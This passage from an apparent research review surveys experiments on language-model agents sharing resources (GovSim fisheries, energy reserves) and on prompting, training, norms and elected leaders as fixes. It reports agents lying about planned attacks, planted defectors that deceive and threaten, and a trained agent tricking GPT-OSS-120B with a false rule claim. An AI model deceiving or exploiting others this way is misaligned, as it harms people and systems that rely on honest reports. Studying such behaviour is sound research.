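The transcripts help explain why talking worked. In most conversations, the agents agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one. Piatti and colleagues used GPT-4-turbo to sort the agents' statements, and it classified 54 percent as negotiation, 45 percent as sharing information or proposing solutions, and only 1 percent as excuses or punishment. Its detailed labels matched those of a human annotator 72 percent of the time. Agents that had overfished usually avoided the subject instead of arguing for a larger share.

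The first conversation comes after the first harvest, so it cannot help a group that has already emptied the lake. Curvo and colleagues' mixed groups illustrate the problem. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent survived all twelve months. With three DeepSeek agents and two GPT-4o-mini agents, one run in three survived, and with two and three, the lake collapsed almost immediately. If each DeepSeek agent takes 10 tons in the first month and each GPT-4o-mini agent takes 20, a group with one GPT-4o-mini agent has 40 tons left in the lake, but a group with four has only 10.

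When the lake lasted beyond the first month, GPT-4o-mini agents usually reduced their catches after the others proposed a limit. Curvo and colleagues conclude that strong models can teach weaker ones to cooperate. But a group of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted only 3.7 months on average, while groups made up only of GPT-4-turbo agents had always lasted twelve.

### Poor forecasts, poor arithmetic, greed or poor coordination

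Piatti and colleagues suspect that most models fail because they cannot foresee how their actions will affect the group. They gave each model four sets of 150 problems and compared its accuracy with its survival time:

| Skill | Share of variation in survival time that it predicts (R²) |
|---|---|
| Understanding how the simulation works | 0.69 |
| Calculating the limit, assuming equal catches | 0.76 |
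| Calculating the limit, with own beliefs about the others | 0.82 |
| Choosing a sustainable catch without the group | 0.92 |

The paper's introduction highlights the ability to form beliefs about others and gives its correlation with survival time as 0.83. But an R² of 0.82 would mean a correlation of about 0.91, so the 0.83 may be an R². Either way, a model's choice of catch on its own was a better predictor. Even the best models chose a sustainable catch at most 30 percent of the time in that test, which suggests many of them relied on the group to correct them. Since more capable models tend to do better on all four tests, the correlations cannot show which skill matters.

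Yuan and colleagues tested the role of beliefs more directly by using three prompts that had agents predict what the others would do before choosing a harvest. In the fishery, two of the prompts raised the survival score from the ordinary prompt's 46.5 percent to 63.3 and 80.7 percent, but the third lowered it to 29.2 percent. In the pollution scenario, the three prompts changed the score from 11.7 percent to 13.7, 23.0 and 8.3 percent. Yuan and colleagues explain that an agent that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first. Better predictions can therefore speed up the collapse when the others are about to take too much.

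GPT-4o-mini's failures look more like a miscalculation. In Curvo and colleagues' fishery, its agents each caught exactly 20 tons in every run. An agent would get this number by dividing 100 tons equally among five fishers without accounting for the fish needed to reproduce.

The same mistake could explain a puzzling result. Curvo and colleagues rewrote the fishery as a shared house in which the agents have to make some sacrifice to clear away trash. They consider the two versions mathematically equivalent, but GPT-4o-mini and most of the other models that had emptied the lake kept the house livable for all twelve months. Curvo and colleagues attribute this to loss aversion, the tendency to try harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. But dividing everything equally among the agents would clean the house and empty the lake, so the models may have succeeded in the house without understanding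 the problem any better.

There is also some evidence of greed. In one of the mixed groups, a GPT-4o-mini agent told the others that it had caught 20 tons because it thought this might help it get ahead. It said this only after another agent had criticized its catch, so the explanation is weak evidence of its motive. Universalization prompts, which give agents the limit and describe what happens if everyone exceeds it, help many weaker models, but this improvement is equally consistent with the agents having overused the resource because of poor forecasting or because of poor arithmetic.

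A model's greed also doesn't predict whether it will preserve the lake. DeepSeek-V3 nearly always defected in Li and Shirado's one-shot prisoner's dilemma but managed the fishery almost perfectly. The two results are compatible, because a selfish agent has a reason to conserve fish that it can catch later. If selfish agents know which month is the last, however, they have no reason to conserve in that month, and therefore none in the month before, and so on back to the first. The same reasoning rules out cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with a known final round. GPT-4-turbo's agents evidently did not reason this way. They averaged 120 tons without ever exceeding the limit, so they must have taken 10 tons every month, including the last.

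The fishery is also easy to solve when the agents have no conflict. *Kant-Q* (2026) describes a learning program with no language model that finds a single action for all five agents by trial and error. Each agent then catches the full 120 tons. Since one choice applies to everyone, no agent can gain at the others' expense, and each maximizes its own catch by preserving the lake.

Agents that can't talk to each other may fail to agree on a common limit, even if none of them wants more than its share. Yuan and colleagues used their own prompt to have each agent work out whether the group needs to divide the resource and which part is its own. In the fishery, this raised the survival score to 99.0 percent without any messages between agents. Poor coordination is probably a large part of the problem for this model. But the agents also read in the prompt that whatever one of them takes is lost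 to the others, which may have made them more considerate or better at forecasting.

Why groups exhaust the stock seems to depend on the model. Agents that emptied the lake in the first month often misjudged how much they could safely take, and they talked too late to correct the mistake. Agents running on more capable models can work out the limit but may still need a way to agree on it.

### When holding back is costly

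In GovSim, agents do not need any minimum catch, so they lose little by fishing cautiously. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studies a resource that cannot meet everyone's needs. Four agents running on the same model act as small electricity producers. Each has a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) by day and needs 10 kWh at night, which leaves the group 11 kWh short per round. An agent can store its surplus, give some of it to a shared reserve, cut part of its demand or draw on the reserve. The public grid supplies the rest.

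The reserve holds 60 kWh and renews fastest when it is half full. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied only the speed of renewal, setting the most the reserve could regain in a round above, equal to or below the 11 kWh the group needed. They told each agent to keep its own electricity service going and warned that heavy use could reduce future capacity for everyone. The agents could not talk or see one another's past choices, and they did not know that the run would last 24 rounds.

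The researchers compared the agents with two calculated benchmarks. A social planner picks one policy for all four agents to maximize the group's total service. Under open access, each agent picks the policy best for itself, given what the others do. Both calculations discount future service. At a discount factor of 0.95, service ten rounds away counts about 60 percent as much as service now, and at 0.90, about 35 percent.

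The table shows the reserve gap, the average shortfall below the half-full level. It is 0 if the reserve never ends a round below half full and 1 if the reserve is always empty.

| Most the reserve can regain per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Grok 4.3 | Open access, 0.95 | Open access, 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11.00 kWh | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
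| 10.00 kWh | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 | 0 | 0.356 |
| 9.17 kWh | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 | 0 | 0.582 |

All three models preserved the reserve when it could meet their needs, even without conversation, but drained it when it could not. In the last row, the group is short by only 1.83 kWh per round, a gap it could have closed if each agent had given up about 0.46 kWh, less than 5 percent of its nightly demand. The reserve still ran practically dry in 29 of 30 runs, and more than 93 percent of the emergency power from the grid came in the second half. The agents overdrew the reserve gradually, unlike those in the early GovSim runs, which took everything at once. Over the first twelve rounds, GPT-5.4-mini's requests averaged just 4 percent more than the reserve's maximum recovery rate.

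In the benchmark calculations, agents deplete the reserve only when they are both self-interested and impatient. Self-interested agents with a discount factor of 0.95 preserve it, and so does the social planner in the scarcest condition, even with a factor of 0.90. Grok's results almost match those of the self-interested, impatient agents.

This comparison describes the outcome and does not measure how the models value the future. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that limited planning, a poor understanding of renewal and failed coordination could all produce the same pattern. The benchmarks are also approximate, because they cover only agents that contribute, cut and request constant fractions, and they assume an endless future although the runs lasted 24 rounds.

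In the scarcest condition, greater reasoning effort reduced Gemini's gap from 0.455 to 0.102 but made no statistically significant difference for GPT-5.4-mini or Grok.

### Planted defectors

A group that can manage a resource on its own may still fail if an uncooperative member joins. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents establish their habits for three months and then added a newcomer that had not seen the earlier discussions. Its instructions were to maximize its own profit and disregard the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53.3 percent to 33.3 percent, and the average gain fell from 66.0 to 34.8.

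If the newcomer experiment also had 15 runs, the fall in survival amounts to only three runs and could easily be chance. The fall in equality from 94.4 to 71.7 percent is clearer evidence that the newcomer took more than the others. In some runs, the group persuaded the newcomer to accept the limit despite its selfish instructions, perhaps because preserving the stock was also in its own interest.

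Kulshreshtha and colleagues made their defectors harder to persuade by replacing one of the four agents with a defector that followed a plan for all twelve months. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote several candidate plans, rejected those that broke the rules, scored the rest on criteria such as payoff and persuasiveness, and revised the highest-scoring plan after every turn. There were six kinds of defector: one was openly greedy, one lied, one made threats, one punished others, one rushed to take resources first, and one hoarded out of fear. The results for defectors are averages over all six.

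| Model | Survival rate, no defector | Survival rate, one defector | Months, no defector | Months, one defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 20% | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 0% | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 80% | 0% | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20% | 0% | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | 33% | 20% | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In one of the greedy plans, an agent takes 25 tons every month. If the other three keep taking 10 each, the stock falls from 100 to 90, 70 and 30 tons, and the lake is empty after the fourth month. The others could save it by cutting their catches to 8 tons each, because the total would then be 49. But the defector would then get three times as much fish as anyone else, which would give a second agent a reason to do the same.

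Under the punishing plan, once anyone takes more than 8 tons, the punisher takes 40 tons every month for the rest of the run. Agents in GovSim cannot fine or exclude anyone, so their only material punishment is overfishing. This harms the innocent along with the guilty, as Dawes warned about retaliation in groups. Punishing defectors still did the least damage of the six, since they cooperated until someone else broke the limit. The stock collapsed fastest under greedy defectors and those that rushed to take resources first, and more slowly under liars.

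These results measure how much harm a determined defector can do when the other agents have no institutions to restrain it. They provide little evidence of how often an ordinary agent would become one, because the researchers gave the defector both its motive and its plan.

### Lies that nobody planted

Agents may also mislead one another without being instructed to. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) placed 20 GPT-5-mini agents in a game with a shared environment and armed conflict. Agents build industry and military forces, and can attack their neighbours to steal industry. Both industry and military forces can wear down the environment, and if it runs out, everyone loses. The prompt includes the false claim that green industry can restore the environment.

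Each agent can announce whom it will attack next turn, if anyone. Bhandary and colleagues compared these announcements with what the agents then did and counted every mismatch as a lie. By this standard, 44 percent of announcements were false when the prompt did not mention lying, and 65 percent were false when it permitted lying.

The 44 percent figure probably overstates deliberate deception. Most false announcements were threats that agents did not carry out or attacks on a different target from the one named. A change in the situation by the next turn could explain both. Promising peace and then attacking, the least ambiguous kind of betrayal, made up only about 0.4 to 2 percent of announcements.

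The announcements seem to have been useful even though so many were false. The environment was exhausted by the end of 40 percent of runs without announcements, compared with 7 percent of runs with them. But announcements did not reduce the number of attacks, and fewer individual agents survived. When agents could see how truthful their neighbours had been, the overall rate of false announcements stayed about the same, but the share of the environment that remained at the end rose from 40 to 54 percent in runs without permission to lie.

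Telling agents how much of the environment was left did not make them more careful. When the environment started out abundant, agents who could see the total preserved 57 percent of it, compared with 73 percent for agents who could not. Bhandary and colleagues suggest that agents used the resource less cautiously once they knew that plenty remained. When it started out scarce, agents exhausted it in every run, with or without the information. The abstract says the information reduced depletion, but these detailed results do not support that.

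## Interventions on the agents through instructions and training

Experimenters can change how agents play a game without changing its rules, by editing the agents' prompts or training the model that runs them. Sometimes a small edit is enough. Agents running on GPT-4o-mini normally empty GovSim's lake in the first month, but with one extra sentence in their prompts, for a full year they caught as much as the lake could sustain.

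### Universalization

The extra sentence is based on universalization, which means judging an action by what would happen if everyone did it. People reason this way about social dilemmas, and Piatti and colleagues hoped it would make the long-term damage from overfishing more obvious to agents. They added a statement to each agent's memory that if everyone takes more than a certain amount, the stock will shrink next month. The program calculates this amount from the current stock. The paper defines it as the limit for the whole group, which is 50 tons in a full lake, but the prompt presumably gave each agent's share of 10 tons, since a warning against everyone taking more than 50 would be useless.

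Piatti and colleagues tested the sentence on all their models except Claude 3 Opus, which cost too much to run. Excluding two cases that already lasted the full year, the sentence added an average of 4 months of survival and 29 units of catch per agent. Efficiency rose by 24 percent, which must mean percentage points, because 29 is 24 percent of the maximum catch of 120.

Curvo and colleagues repeated the test in the fishery, with three runs per model:

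| Model | Months survived, without the sentence | Months survived, with it | Tons caught per agent, with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 | 12.0 | 120.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.0 | 12.0 | 88.7 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.0 | 12.0 | 74.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.0 | 12.0 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.0 | 7.7 | 60.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 6.7 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.3 | 2.3 | 25.9 |
| Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 20.0 |
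| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 115.9 |

The table omits catches from the runs without the sentence because some of the published figures cannot be right. The GPT-3.5 agents are reported to have caught 29.3 tons each from a lake that collapsed in its first month, but the lake held only 100 tons, or 20 for each of the five agents. Curvo and colleagues also write that Qwen2.5-7B did worse with the sentence, which contradicts their data. The large changes in survival time are more reliable, and they agree with the original study.

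### A principle or a number?

The sentence gives the agents a fact about the lake that includes the sustainable limit, which they would otherwise have to calculate. Curvo and colleagues describe it as a way of getting agents to ask themselves what would happen if everybody did the same, but it contains no question and no statement that overfishing is wrong.

GPT-4o's results suggest that the number matters a great deal. Its agents fished too cautiously without the sentence, catching only 71.3 tons each, but caught 115.9 tons with it. A moral warning against taking too much gives a cautious agent no reason to take more, but such an agent can tell from a number how much is safe to take. GPT-4o-mini's agents went from 20 tons each to exactly 10.

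Knowing the limit can't be the whole explanation, though, because the two Llama-2 models had the same information and still emptied the lake. An agent that looks only one month ahead gains by exceeding the limit even if it knows what the limit is. The models that complied must therefore have looked further ahead, been willing to hold back, or followed whatever figure they saw.

Both studies compare the full sentence with no sentence, so neither can separate the effect of the principle from that of the calculation. A better experiment would use four prompts. One would contain only the principle, asking each agent to consider what would happen if all five did what it is about to do. Another would contain only the number, stating that a sustainable share is 10 tons. A third would contain both, and a fourth neither. If the number alone worked as well as the full sentence, universalization would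 explain little of the improvement.

A fifth version could give a false limit of 15 tons. Five catches of 15 tons would leave 25, which would regrow to only 50, halving the stock in a month. An agent that worked this out would see that the limit was too high, while one that copied the number would catch 15 tons and contribute to the decline.

### Future consequences, personas and relationships

A prompt can also ask agents to predict the effects of their actions without supplying the answer. Nguyen et al. (2025), in *Navigating Social Dilemmas with LLM-Based Agents via Consideration of Future Consequences*, used an idea from social psychology to build agents that weigh the later effects of an action before choosing it. When prompted directly for decisions, these agents used the shared resource more sustainably and earned more for the population. In more complex environments, they also talked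 with each other more productively.

The advantage of Nguyen et al.'s approach is that nobody has to calculate the right limit for the agents. But it depends more on the model's ability to predict, and one of Yuan et al.'s forecasting prompts made the fishery collapse sooner.

Personas are meant to change an agent's goals. In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2025) gave GPT-3.5 cooperative, competitive, altruistic and self-interested personas. The agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to give away. The personas shifted behaviour somewhat in the expected direction, more clearly in the dictator game, where there is no partner to respond to. In the repeated game, there was some evidence that agents with the cooperative persona responded to how their partner had played.

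An altruistic persona may do little on its own to make an agent cooperate. Half of the agents in Ren and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma were altruistic, but without reputations even they mostly defected.

In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) used prompts to describe GovSim agents' relationships instead of their characters. An added paragraph labels pairs of agents as positive or negative on one of three scales: how favourably they regard each other, how much they believe each other, or how readily they follow each other's proposals. Every agent sees the same labels. The researchers tested four models in groups of three and five agents, with five runs per condition, and combined GovSim's measures into one score that gives most weight to survival and restraint.

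In groups of three, agents with entirely positive relationships clearly outscored those with entirely negative ones in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and scale. This comparison doesn't show whether friendliness helped or hostility hurt. Compared with prompts that left out relationships, positive relationships helped much less consistently. In groups of five, GPT-4.1's scores hardly changed, Llama-3.3-70B's improved substantially in several configurations, and those of GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen-3-32B rose in some cases and fell in others. Even describing the relationships as neutral lowered the score in 11 of 12 combinations for groups of three.

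The choice of which pairs to label makes a surprisingly large difference. With Llama-3.3-70B and positive influence, the score rose by 41.0 points when the labels linked the five agents in a chain, by 27.2 when they formed a star around one agent, and by 0.3 when they formed another branching pattern. Each shape needs only four links to connect five agents, so the prompts probably contained the same number of friendly statements. Either this model is extremely sensitive to details that should hardly matter, or five runs are too few to measure the effect.

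Shen and colleagues also ran debates over factual questions, which suggest that positive relationships can make agents agree more without improving their judgment. In one group of three open-weights models, switching from negative to positive influence raised the share of initial disagreements that ended in unanimity from 33.8 to 76.9 percent. It also raised the share that ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer, from 11.2 to 32.0 percent. Agreement helps a fishing village if the proposed catch limit is sound, but agents that defer to one another may all adopt a first proposal that is too high.

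### Training on moral rewards

Training builds the behaviour into the model, so it does not depend on an instruction that an operator might leave out. In reinforcement learning, the model plays a game many times, and a program scores its moves and adjusts the model so that high-scoring moves become more likely. The score can be the game's payoff or something else the researchers care about.

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained a small language model to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with rewards based on two moral theories. The deontological reward penalizes an agent for breaking a rule, here against defecting on a partner that cooperated in the previous round. The utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' payoffs. During training, the model played against either a tit-for-tat program or another model learning at the same time.

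The utilitarian and deontological rewards differ in how they treat cooperation with a defector. With the payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 used so far, the players together get 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does. Cooperating always adds 1 to the total, so the utilitarian reward favours it even against a partner that always defects. The deontological reward is neutral about how to treat a defector, so an agent can follow its rule either by always cooperating or by playing tit-for-tat. If researchers add a large enough penalty for breaking the rule to the agent's own payoff, the agent has a reason to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors.

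Tennant and colleagues also trained models to be selfish, then switched to a moral reward, which enabled the models to unlearn the selfish strategy. This matters because a developer may discover that a model defects only after training it for something else.

They tested the trained models on four other two-player games, including the stag hunt and chicken, and found that some of the moral strategies generalized. *MoralReason* (2025), which describes a competing training method, objects that these games are too similar to the training game to prove that a model has learned a general moral framework.

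The stag hunt could show more clearly than a count of cooperative moves whether an agent is utilitarian or has merely learned to pick the action that looks cooperative. If a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter and a hare 2, two stag hunters get 8 in total, two hare hunters get 4, and a mismatched pair gets 2. A utilitarian agent should therefore hunt the hare if it is sure that its partner will. An agent that had merely learned to pick the cooperative-looking action would hunt the stag and lower the total from 4 to 2.

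Researchers can also skip the trial and error and train a model on examples of correct choices. Lu, Chen and Hansen (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, did this with GPT-4o, using a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves after the other. They wrote down what each type of agent values, calculated its best choices, and used those as the training examples. One type was purely selfish. The other followed a model from behavioural economics called *homo moralis*, which in its basic form maximizes

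(1 − κ) · π(x, y) + κ · π(x, x).

Here π(x, y) is the agent's payoff when it plays x and its partner plays y, and π(x, x) is what it would get if its partner also played x. The number κ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on π(x, x). In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 2 and defecting is worth 3(1 − κ) + κ, or 3 − 2κ, so the agent cooperates if κ is at least 1/2. The threshold is the same against a defector. Unlike the sentence in GovSim, this formula makes universalization part of the agent's motives, because a selfish agent with the same information would defect.

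### Training against other learners

Rewarding an agent for its own payoff is more common, and it tends to produce defectors in social dilemmas. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from several families on three two-player games. Each agent learned to maximize its own reward against a copy of itself, and all of them became greedy. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, every model cooperated to some extent at first but stopped during training, even though the prompt left the game unnamed and labelled the actions A and B.

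The most elaborate of the three games is Trust-and-Split, in which two players divide ten coins each round. Each player gets a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. Each player sends one message, and then both state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the program divides the coins in proportion to their claims. Both hands then become public, so lies about them can be detected.

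If the player with the winning hand takes all ten coins, the pair earns 100 per round, or 50 each on average as the hands change. If both always demand ten coins, they get five each, worth 50 to one player and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. Agents trained on their own payoff settled on the second outcome. They told the truth about their hands but still demanded all the coins.

The remedy that Piche and colleagues tested is Advantage Alignment, an algorithm that some of them had earlier helped to develop for small neural networks. One cycle of training goes roughly like this:

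1. The program sets up a number of different starting situations and plays several complete games from each. The agent plays against itself or an older version of itself.
2. For every move, the program compares what a player went on to earn with the average from the other games that began in the same situation. The difference is the move's advantage. It is positive if the player did better than usual.
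3. The program combines the two players' advantages into a weight for the move.
4. It adjusts the model to make moves with positive weights more likely and moves with negative weights less likely.

The third step is what sets the method apart. Ordinary training uses only A, the agent's own advantage from the move. Advantage Alignment uses

A + βγ · S · B,

where B is the partner's advantage at that point, S is the sum of the agent's own earlier advantages with recent ones counting most, β sets the strength of the extra term, and γ discounts the future. If the agent has done well so far, S is positive and the extra term rewards moves that help the partner. If it has done badly, S is negative and the term rewards moves that hurt the partner.

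Suppose a cooperative move has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 2 for its partner, and β and γ are both 1. When S is 1, the weight is −1 + 2 = 1, and training makes cooperation more likely. When S is −1, the weight is −1 − 2 = −3, and training makes it less likely. The agent thus learns something like tit-for-tat without being given the rule. When the researchers removed the extra term, training produced greedy agents again, and average earnings in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 2.96 points a round to 1.0.

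Prompting was less effective than training. When Piche and colleagues told an untrained model to reciprocate, its behaviour resembled tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, but it did not cooperate robustly in the other two games.

### Can selfish agents exploit cooperative ones?

The main objection to all of these interventions is that selfish agents can exploit cooperative ones. Backmann and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ethical constraints encouraged cooperation but also made models easier for self-interested agents to exploit. People would then have a reason to pick a selfish agent, and if they switch to whichever agent earns most, the cooperative ones disappear.

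Trust-and-Split puts numbers on this. Besides the selfish agents, Piche and colleagues trained cooperators on the sum of both players' rewards, which is the same idea as Tennant and colleagues' utilitarian reward. The table gives average earnings per round, over eight training runs:

| Agent | Partner | Agent earns | Partner earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Selfish | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator | Cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
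| Cooperator | Selfish | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Selfish | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

A selfish agent earns more than a cooperator does, both against a cooperator (50.6 instead of 49.9) and against another selfish agent (27.5 instead of 17.5). Selfish agents would therefore spread through any mixture of the two, as they do in the prisoner's dilemma without a mechanism.

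Training can also produce conditional cooperators, which stop cooperating when the other side does. An Advantage Alignment agent scores 1.3 points less than a selfish agent would against a selfish opponent, but 11.6 points more against one of its own kind. If x is the share of Advantage Alignment agents in an otherwise selfish population, they do better on average when 11.6x > 1.3(1 − x), or when x is above about 10 percent. Above that share, someone who cares only about profit would choose the conditional cooperator.

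Piche and colleagues also froze an Advantage Alignment agent and trained a new agent to earn as much as possible against it. The new agent learned to cooperate rather than exploit it. A second agent, trained the same way against GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weights OpenAI model running with low reasoning effort, began to exploit that model after about 50 training steps. It claimed, for example, that scissors beat rock and that it therefore deserved more coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this.

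That result also shows that the reply is incomplete. Conditional cooperation works better than selfishness when there are enough other conditional cooperators. Where most potential partners cooperate unconditionally, the selfish agent still does better, earning 50.6 from an unconditional cooperator compared with Advantage Alignment's 44.9. Advantage Alignment agents also took the larger share when paired with unconditional cooperators in the item-division game without messages, earning 134 to their partners' 102.7.

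The training is also unreliable. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy behaviour, and all the successful ones used Qwen 2.5 models. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on Olmo3 7B, all three runs broke down and the model's outputs became malformed. The algorithm requires the partner's rewards during training, though not afterwards, and a developer can supply them by training an agent against copies of itself.

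There is little evidence on whether the effects of training carry over to new situations. Piche and colleagues trained an agent for each game and tested it in that game against unfamiliar opponents, so we can infer little from their results about whether an agent that reciprocates in the coin game would also do so in the fishery. Reciprocating would be harder in the fishery anyway, because a conditional cooperator can retaliate there only by overfishing, which also hurts the agents that kept to the limit.

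## Interventions on the group through norms, leaders, sanctions and laws

However well an agent is trained, it cannot stop another agent from emptying the lake. A group may be able to, if it has rules and some way to enforce them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that human communities can manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems under rules they make themselves. She drew eight principles from the cases that lasted, and three of them matter most for simulated groups:

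- People who must obey a rule can take part in changing it.
- Someone monitors how much each user takes.
- Sanctions are graduated: a first offence brings a mild penalty, and repeated or serious offences bring heavier ones.

Monitoring is much easier in a simulation than in a village, because the program records every catch automatically. Villagers who guard a forest have to give up their own time, so each would rather someone else did it.

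### Norms that agents propose and vote on

Agents in GovSim are told how the lake regrows. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) withheld this information in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, so their agents had to infer the effects of fishing from experience. In each round, an agent chooses how hard to fish, may pay to punish another agent, and sees how a few others have done. It then proposes a norm in plain language. The group votes, and the winning norm is added to every agent's prompt for the next round. The program does not enforce the norm, so the agents judge for themselves whether another agent has broken it.

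The lake is also less forgiving. If R fish remain after the harvest and the lake can hold K, the stock grows by

r · R · (1 − R/K),

which is largest when the lake is half full and then equals rK/4. In the harsh version r is 0.2, so the stock can regrow by at most 5 percent of the lake's capacity per round. In the rich version r is 0.6 and the maximum is 15 percent, compared with 50 percent in GovSim. Each agent must also eat a fixed amount every round. A run ends when the stock collapses or any agent starves, so excessive restraint can end it too.

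Gupta and colleagues ran seven models for up to 50 rounds. Agents started with altruistic norms (such as "Preserve the lake for future generations"), selfish norms, or a mixture across the group. In the rich lake, the choice of model explained 28 percent of the variation in survival time, and the starting norms explained only 2 percent. Groups running on DeepSeek-R1 often reached round 50, while those on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 typically ended near round 30 whatever norms they started with. GPT-4o's groups barely changed their target for fishing effort, while DeepSeek-R1's groups adjusted their target early and cautiously raised it after round 40.

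With three of the models, the researchers also removed the vote, the information about other agents' results, or both:

| What agents have | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Neither | 16.2 |
| Others' results only | 17.6 |
| Both | about 23 |
| Vote only | 27.1 |

The figure for both is inferred from the other three and the overall average of 20.98. Voting apparently helped much more than learning from others, and adding learning to voting may have done harm. One possible reason, which Gupta and colleagues suggest for groups that start out selfish, is that an agent that imitates the highest earner may be imitating whoever overfishes most. Those groups lasted 38.2 rounds on average when they could vote but not see others' results. But voting alone did little for GPT-4o, whose groups lasted only 16.7 rounds, compared with 32.3 for the other two models.

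All four versions let agents punish one another, so the experiment cannot show whether the norms would work without the threat of punishment. Gupta and colleagues found that cooperation collapsed faster once they disabled punishment, but only in a separate simulation whose agents follow fixed formulas instead of prompting a language model.

### Returning the catch

*Restitution Over Deterrence* tests a sanction that lets the group vote by majority to return an offender's catch to the lake immediately. A fine may deter the next offence, but it does not bring back the fish already taken. In the paper's fishing commons, one adversarial agent normally brings the stock to zero within two or three rounds, and social pressure does not prevent this. With the sanction, results improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four model families, with eight runs each.

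The timing of restitution matters, as an example with GovSim's numbers shows. Suppose four agents catch 10 tons each and a fifth takes the remaining 60. Without restitution, the lake is empty and the other four can never fish again. If the group returns the 60 tons before the fish reproduce, the stock grows back to its limit of 100. The group can do this without the offender's consent and without overfishing in retaliation.

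This is stronger evidence for sanctions than the public goods games in which agents could choose a sanctioning group. In those games, some reasoning models spent more on punishment than they gained from it. Restitution takes nothing from the punishers, but it requires someone to reverse the catch, which is easy for a program and much harder once an agent has sold the fish.

### Elected leaders

Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, added leader elections to GovSim. Before each harvest, four candidates write agendas for managing the stock, and the remaining agents vote. The candidate with the most votes becomes leader. Every agent reads the winning agenda before fishing but doesn't have to follow it. Only the leader sees the true catches, and the leader reports on them to the group and opens the discussion.

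The candidates have different personas. Altruists put the group's reward ahead of their own, prosocial candidates aim for a high group reward, individualists look after themselves, and competitive candidates want to earn more than the others. The other agents have neutral descriptions. A run lasts up to six cycles. After each harvest, the remaining stock is multiplied by a random factor between 1 and 3.

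Over 640 runs with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups with elected leaders caught 55.4 percent more in total than groups without leaders and survived 128.6 percent longer. They also did better than groups with a fixed leader, catching 16.7 percent more. The results for eight GPT-4o agents whose prompts encouraged honesty show where these gains come from:

| Leadership | Total catch | Cycles survived (of 6) | Survival rate |
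|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118.1 | 1.9 | 0% |
| Fixed, competitive | 101.2 | 1.1 | 0% |
| Fixed, individualist | 165.1 | 3.2 | 40% |
| Fixed, altruistic | 181.9 | 5.2 | 80% |
| Fixed, prosocial | 220.6 | 5.8 | 90% |
| Elected, average | 178.6 | 4.5 | 63% |

A permanent prosocial leader did better than elected leaders did on average. The average for all fixed leaders is lower than the elected leaders' 178.6 only because it includes the competitive leader, whose groups always collapsed. The other three kinds of fixed leader average 189.2. So the main benefit of elections here seems to be keeping bad candidates out of office. The agents mostly elected prosocial and altruistic candidates, and competitive candidates often got no votes.

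The comparison with leaderless groups is confounded because four of the eight agents in a group with elections have candidate personas, and these agents fish too. Altruistic candidates caught between 3 and 5 tons per cycle, less than the 6.25 tons per agent that a full lake could sustain. Part of the improvement may therefore come from having more restrained agents in the group rather than from the election. The result with a single fixed prosocial leader is better evidence that leadership itself helps, because one restrained agent among eight could not save enough fish to explain a rise in survival from 0 to 90 percent. A fairer test of elections would choose a leader at random from the same four candidates.

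Elections did not restrain the losing candidates either. In groups with one candidate of each type, the competitive candidate still took about 11.5 tons per cycle. Faulkner and colleagues also note a contrary result in another simulation, Port of Mars, where less altruistic leaders were better at keeping a colony alive. The proposed explanation was that selfish leaders were better at pressuring others to contribute. A group could benefit from leaders who take no more than a fair share or from leaders who make everyone else contribute, but the second kind is dangerous when nobody can vote them out.

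### One agent with the power to take everything

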